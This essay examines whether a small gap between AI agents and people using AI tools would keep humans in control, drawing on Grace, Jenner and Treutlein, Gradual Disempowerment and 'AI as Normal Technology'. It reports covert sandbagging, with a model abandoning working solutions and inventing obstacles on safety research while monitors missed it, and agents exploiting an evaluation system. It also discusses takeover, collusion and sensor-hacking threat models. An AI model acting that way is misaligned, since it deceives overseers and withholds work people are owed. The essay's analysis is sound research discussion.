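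Carlo Pagano, also a mathematician, had a similar role in a result that Google DeepMind posted on 2 December. He guided a team of AI agents running on an internal version of the company's Gemini 4 model, and together they proved one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of certain objects in number theory. Radar Digital describes the result in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026).

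The third result needed less from people. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Most computer scientists believed that the time needed to solve it had to grow exponentially with the number of variables. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported a method whose running time grows more slowly than that. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input.

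| Result | What the person did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge guided the approach | Claude went well beyond him near the end |
| One case of Cohen–Lenstra | Pagano guided the agents | A team of agents worked on the proof |
| 3-SAT algorithm | Nothing, for the core idea | Claude found the core algorithm |

Grace's prediction looks wrong for mathematics of this kind. In the 3-SAT case, a machine found the decisive idea without anyone directing it, and in the Cohen–Lenstra case, the person was guiding agents rather than using a tool. Her 2024 revision, in which people can also use agents, fits the two guided results better.

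It is harder to tell how much the guidance helped. Nobody has published a matched attempt at the Riemann hypothesis by the same model without Alpöge, or by Alpöge with a tool that waited for his instructions at every step. He may have saved Claude months of fruitless work, or only a few days. The laboratories also announce their successes, so we can't tell from these three cases how often agents fail without a guide.

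Mathematics suits AI agents unusually well because a computer can check the work. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. People had to check that it proved the right theorem, but they didn't have to follow the argument. In most other work, somebody still has to read the result and decide whether it is good.

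Laboratory scientists spend much of their time on experiments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports on a study in which Anthropic analyzed more than 207,000 scientific sessions with Claude. Anthropic estimated that AI could eventually multiply scientific output by up to 16, but that current technology multiplies it by about two in computational fields. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Unless the laboratory is automated, an agent also needs a person to carry out the experiments. Grace could therefore be right that the gap between agents and people with AI tools is small in laboratory science, even if agents take over the thinking.

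## Would a small gap keep people in control?

Grace infers that if AI agents are only slightly better than people with AI tools, AI systems would gain power slowly, so people would have time to subsidize human involvement or put AI at a disadvantage in the economy.

In a simple model, firms run by AI agents start with 1% of the world's capital, firms run by people with AI tools have the rest, and both reinvest everything they earn. The human-run firms earn 5% a year. If the AI-run firms earn 6%, they take about 485 years to own half of all capital. At 10% they take 99 years, and at 25% they take 26. In the 6% case, a tax that cut the AI-run firms' returns by one percentage point would stop the shift.

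But agents can take over work without waiting for capital to grow. An owner can replace a manager with an agent in an afternoon, and customers can switch to a slightly cheaper supplier within months. Where everyone buys the best offer, a 1% lead may be enough to win most of a market. The pressure to hand work to agents therefore depends on how strong the competition is as well as the size of the gap.

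Grace's comparison also leaves out price, which could give employers a strong reason to drop the person even if people with AI tools matched agents in ability. In the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, even the more expensive OpenHands agent cost about a tenth as much as a freelancer, though it did worse work. If its work had been equally good, employers would have had a reason to prefer it unless a subsidy covered about 90% of the freelancer's price.

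### Is it only a delay?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, read most of Grace's objections to the third step as reasons AI might overpower humanity a bit later, rather than not at all. He argued that even if people are powerful because they work together and have tools, groups of AIs will eventually work together too, and AIs will also use tools and invent new ones. Once AIs can start their own companies, he argued, human distrust will stop mattering because the AIs will only need to trust each other, and some of them may be copies of the same system.

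His point about tools leaves the question mostly open, because Grace already compares people and agents that have equally advanced technology. A new invention widens the gap only if the agents keep it to themselves, and she expects they will mostly sell their work. Still, an agent that wanted power would have a reason to hold back the few inventions that mattered most.

The point about companies is stronger, but it assumes that people let AIs run them independently. A company needs a bank account, contracts that courts will enforce and, usually, customers. Governments could deny AI systems all of these, which would be a fairly easy way to apply Grace's remedy. But this would do little about a human owner who signs whatever the AI drafts.

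### Can a person just reject the plan?

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) tried to show that their argument for AI risk still holds if AI is used only as a tool. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. An AI that only gives advice may not meet this definition, but the AI and a person who carries out its plans meet it together, so they apply their argument to the pair.

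A well-run hospital is also goal-directed by that definition. Being goal-directed is dangerous only when combined with bad goals, and this pair includes a person who can say no. The argument works only if that person approves plans that are harmful in ways they don't notice.

Jenner and Treutlein expect this because any system that achieves an objective humanity as a whole currently can't must use new and strange methods. They think most such methods involve steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Training also rewards what looks good to people, which can differ from what is good. Their main example is an AI that hacks the sensors people use to check on things, so that everything seems fine.

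Anyone would cross out "disable the cameras" in a ten-step plan, but they might not recognize that step in a plan of a thousand technical steps. Suppose an adviser finds 100 plans, five of them harmful, and the user spots four of those. If the user picks at random from the remaining 96, the chance of picking the harmful one is about 1%. But the adviser may rank its plans by how good they will look. A plan to fake the results can look better than any plan without faked results, and then the user will probably choose it.

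The right to reject plans protects people when they can judge the plans or test them on a small scale, but it protects them much less on the hardest problems, where they most want AI's help.

People may also stop using that right. According to *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has described a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. An executive who does this may match an AI agent running a rival company, just as a chess player can match an engine by playing all its moves. The gap would then be small because the executive had stopped making those decisions.

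### When the tools improve too

Grace asks whether an AI somewhat more capable than a person could overpower humanity. Jenner and Treutlein also question whether AI will stay at that level. They expect developers to keep building stronger systems until some can overpower humanity. Some goals, such as preventing all diseases, are very hard in themselves, and competition makes others harder. For example, an AI that places political advertisements well enough to win an election will no longer be enough once the other party has one, so both parties will want a better one.

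This doesn't answer Grace if tools improve as fast as agents. In the election example, both parties' systems get much stronger, but neither gains a lead. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, made a similar point in a comment under the response. An AI that could take over the world of 2022 might fail to take over a later world, because people would have learned more about controlling AI and might have AI helpers to keep other systems in check. He observed that modern weapons have made each soldier far more powerful, yet no single soldier can take over even a small city. Soldiers who attempt a coup need others to join them, and they often fail because they can't rely on each other.

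Gleave asked why AIs wouldn't simply work for people, since people own most of the property and working for them would be profitable. He thought the answer depended on whether AIs would collude. They have a lot in common, especially if they are copies, but secret coordination is hard.

An experiment described in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) gives a little evidence on this. Google DeepMind had a group of AI agents work on mathematical problems, with a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of successful solutions. One agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system. Cheating emerged in the group, and other agents later challenged it, all without outside intervention. These agents did not automatically side with one another against the rules. They also had a private channel for reporting problems, but nobody was actively monitoring it, and AI helpers can keep other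 AIs in check on people's behalf only if people hear from them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that AIs would find it worthwhile to trade with people. They argue that a superintelligence could make better use of the resources that keep people alive. But they use "superintelligence" to mean a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning, so their argument assumes a large gap and doesn't show what AIs with a small lead would do.

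A more serious problem for Grace's argument is that equal ability doesn't guarantee safety when attacking is easier than defending. Byrnes thinks small teams, or perhaps even individuals, are already competent enough to start several deadly pandemics at once. He infers that nobody with even moderate competence is trying to destroy the world. Someone who did try wouldn't need to be cleverer than the defenders, who would have to make vaccines, test them and get them to billions of people. Better tools would help the defenders, but much of their work is physical, and AI can't speed it up much.

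Jenner conceded to Gleave that the response hadn't dealt well with this part of Grace's essay. He accepted that people would get better at handling AI, but expected AI to improve much faster. Whether AI helpers could make up the difference would depend on methods for using AI to supervise other AI, and he didn't think anyone yet knew how to make those methods work well enough.

He also accepted another commenter's point that people don't need to reach a permanently safe state, as long as the risk falls fast enough. With a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 63%. If the annual risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth each year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening stays below 10%. This fits Grace's remark that a temporary solution may be enough if another turns up in time. A delay is therefore worth much more if people use it to reduce the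 risk.

### Is a slow takeoff safer?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Grace's inference relies on a slow takeoff being safer than a fast one, and Byrnes wasn't confident that it is. Jenner wrote that he hadn't seen arguments in her essay for why people would be fine in a slow takeoff.

A small gap might keep people in control by letting them learn from mistakes. If AI systems cause small disasters first, developers can fix the cause before the systems become strong enough to cause a large one. Jenner and Treutlein describe two ways this could fail. People might not notice that things were going badly, and gradually end up in a world with almost nothing of value. Or the methods for keeping AI safe might work up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly. An AI that behaved well only until it could take control would cause the second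 kind of failure, and ten years of good behavior would not reveal the problem.

Extra time therefore helps most with problems that people can see, and it has to be long enough for governments to act. Gleave doubted that takeoff would take less than six months, but worried that even years of clear warning might be too little. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of the tasks that AI can do grows 32-fold in 18 months. People's tools also improve in that time, but 18 months is not long for passing a law and putting it into effect.

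### Owning the economy without steering it

Jenner's main answer to Gleave was that AIs might never visibly take over. People would own the whole economy on paper, but find it harder and harder to get what they wanted from it. Gleave wasn't sure this would be worse than the present. He wrote that large companies and states already outwit him now and then, and he is still much better off than in the Stone Age. Jenner replied that pursuing profit or popularity may improve people's lives up to a point, but damage them when AI pursues these goals much harder.

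*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this worry into a full argument. In its account, economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies make what people want to buy. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and so does people's influence over what gets made.

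Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse orders, and they may stop supporting a government that mistreats the population they come from. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from a state that taxes AI companies and uses machines as police. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that plots to gain power.

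In the milder version of their scenario, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the world's resources. Grace described a similar future when talking to Filan. In the harsher version, AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

The paper also challenges Grace's remedies. Governments currently put people at a disadvantage, because employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety and wage rules, while few such costs apply to AI. Governments could change that. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people come to live on state payments, they will depend on a government that no longer needs them. Subsidized jobs would also leave people with little power, because a strike costs an employer almost nothing if AI agents can replace the strikers the same day. And companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit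 on lobbying against the subsidy.

The historical evidence for this argument from incentives is mixed. Norway has drawn enormous revenue from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that people can keep control if they set up good institutions early. But Norway's officials and soldiers are still Norwegians, while in the scenario machines would do those jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Voters might interrupt that progress if the early stages caused unemployment and unrest.

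### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make the best-known recent case that people will stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". They expect its effects on the economy to take decades, because companies have to turn each new method into products, and people then have to adopt those products and change how they work.

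They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence, and that technology has given people more and more power. This is a broader version of Grace's claim that "human level" rises with the tools. They also expect AI to be unable to do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, this would help Grace's argument a lot, because an AI trying to gain power would want to be very good at both.

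Narayanan and Kapoor don't think control requires a person to approve every action. Auditors can test a system before its release, and monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. If audits and monitoring work, people can oversee agents without slowing them down with thousands of hand-offs.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that these methods suit the early stages, when AI is close to human ability. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* grants that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed at that level, but the group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and leave that level far behind. It contrasts ordinary security measures with defending against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. A good password stops most criminals, but an organization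 facing a foreign intelligence service also has to make sure its own staff aren't spies. Similarly, people facing a very capable AI would need to know that it was on their side.

The group argues that an observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits as the limit of human forecasting, and one in 2010 would have taken the best individual forecasters, whom teams then outperformed. Better methods improved people's forecasts, as Grace would expect, but this history gives no reason to think that AI will stop improving at the level people reach with tools.

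The two sides disagree much more about whether the gap will stay small than about what follows if it does. Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity" in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* That exception covers the self-improvement that the AI Futures Project expects, but not gradual disempowerment, which needs no discontinuity.

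### What companies have done

Turner predicted that a big technology company would eventually train an agent even if teams of people and AI were as good at running corporations, because people like to build impressive things that push limits, especially when they can make money from it. He was right that companies would not wait until agents were better than those teams. In early 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent. Later that year, agents were still much less reliable than skilled people at ordinary office work.

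AI agents spread more slowly than AI tools. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organizations were expanding their use of an AI agent, and another 39% said they had begun experimenting with agents. For tools, the AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan is using a tool, so these figures support Grace's premise that people will have good tools. But the group also argues that the boldest users, rather than careful institutions like hospitals, will determine how fast AI spreads. The same objection applies to Grace's argument about trust, because a cautious employer can't stop a reckless competitor from using agents.

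Grace expected employers to give many jobs to less goal-directed systems because they couldn't trust agents. So far, companies have often used agents and kept someone watching them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface, and that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. Experienced users of Claude Code had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. They let it act without asking for approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%.

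That works only if problems are visible. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported a case in which the problems were mostly hidden. OpenAI said its staff had seen the GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research on making AI more capable, but about 10% when it was presented as safety research. The model didn't reveal that it was doing worse work, and the company's monitors mostly missed the drop. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts and thought that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right.

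In Grace's argument, an employer is supposed to reduce an agent's lead over a person with AI tools by whatever is lost because the agent can't be trusted. Few ordinary employers would think to measure that loss as OpenAI did. It gave an agent running on its own model matched tasks under two descriptions, and the agent completed over a third less when the work was safety research. Reliability is a problem even when an agent conceals nothing. A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), recommends that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because it has lagged behind accuracy.

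Even an employer who knew the agent's faults exactly would rely on it more than is good for everyone else. Suppose using an agent earns a company $1 million and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of control that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 million, but the company bears almost none of it, so it uses the agent. A tax or a liability rule could make the company pay for the risk, and a small gap would help, because companies would give up less by using people instead. But a government would have to estimate the risk before anything had gone wrong, which would be difficult.
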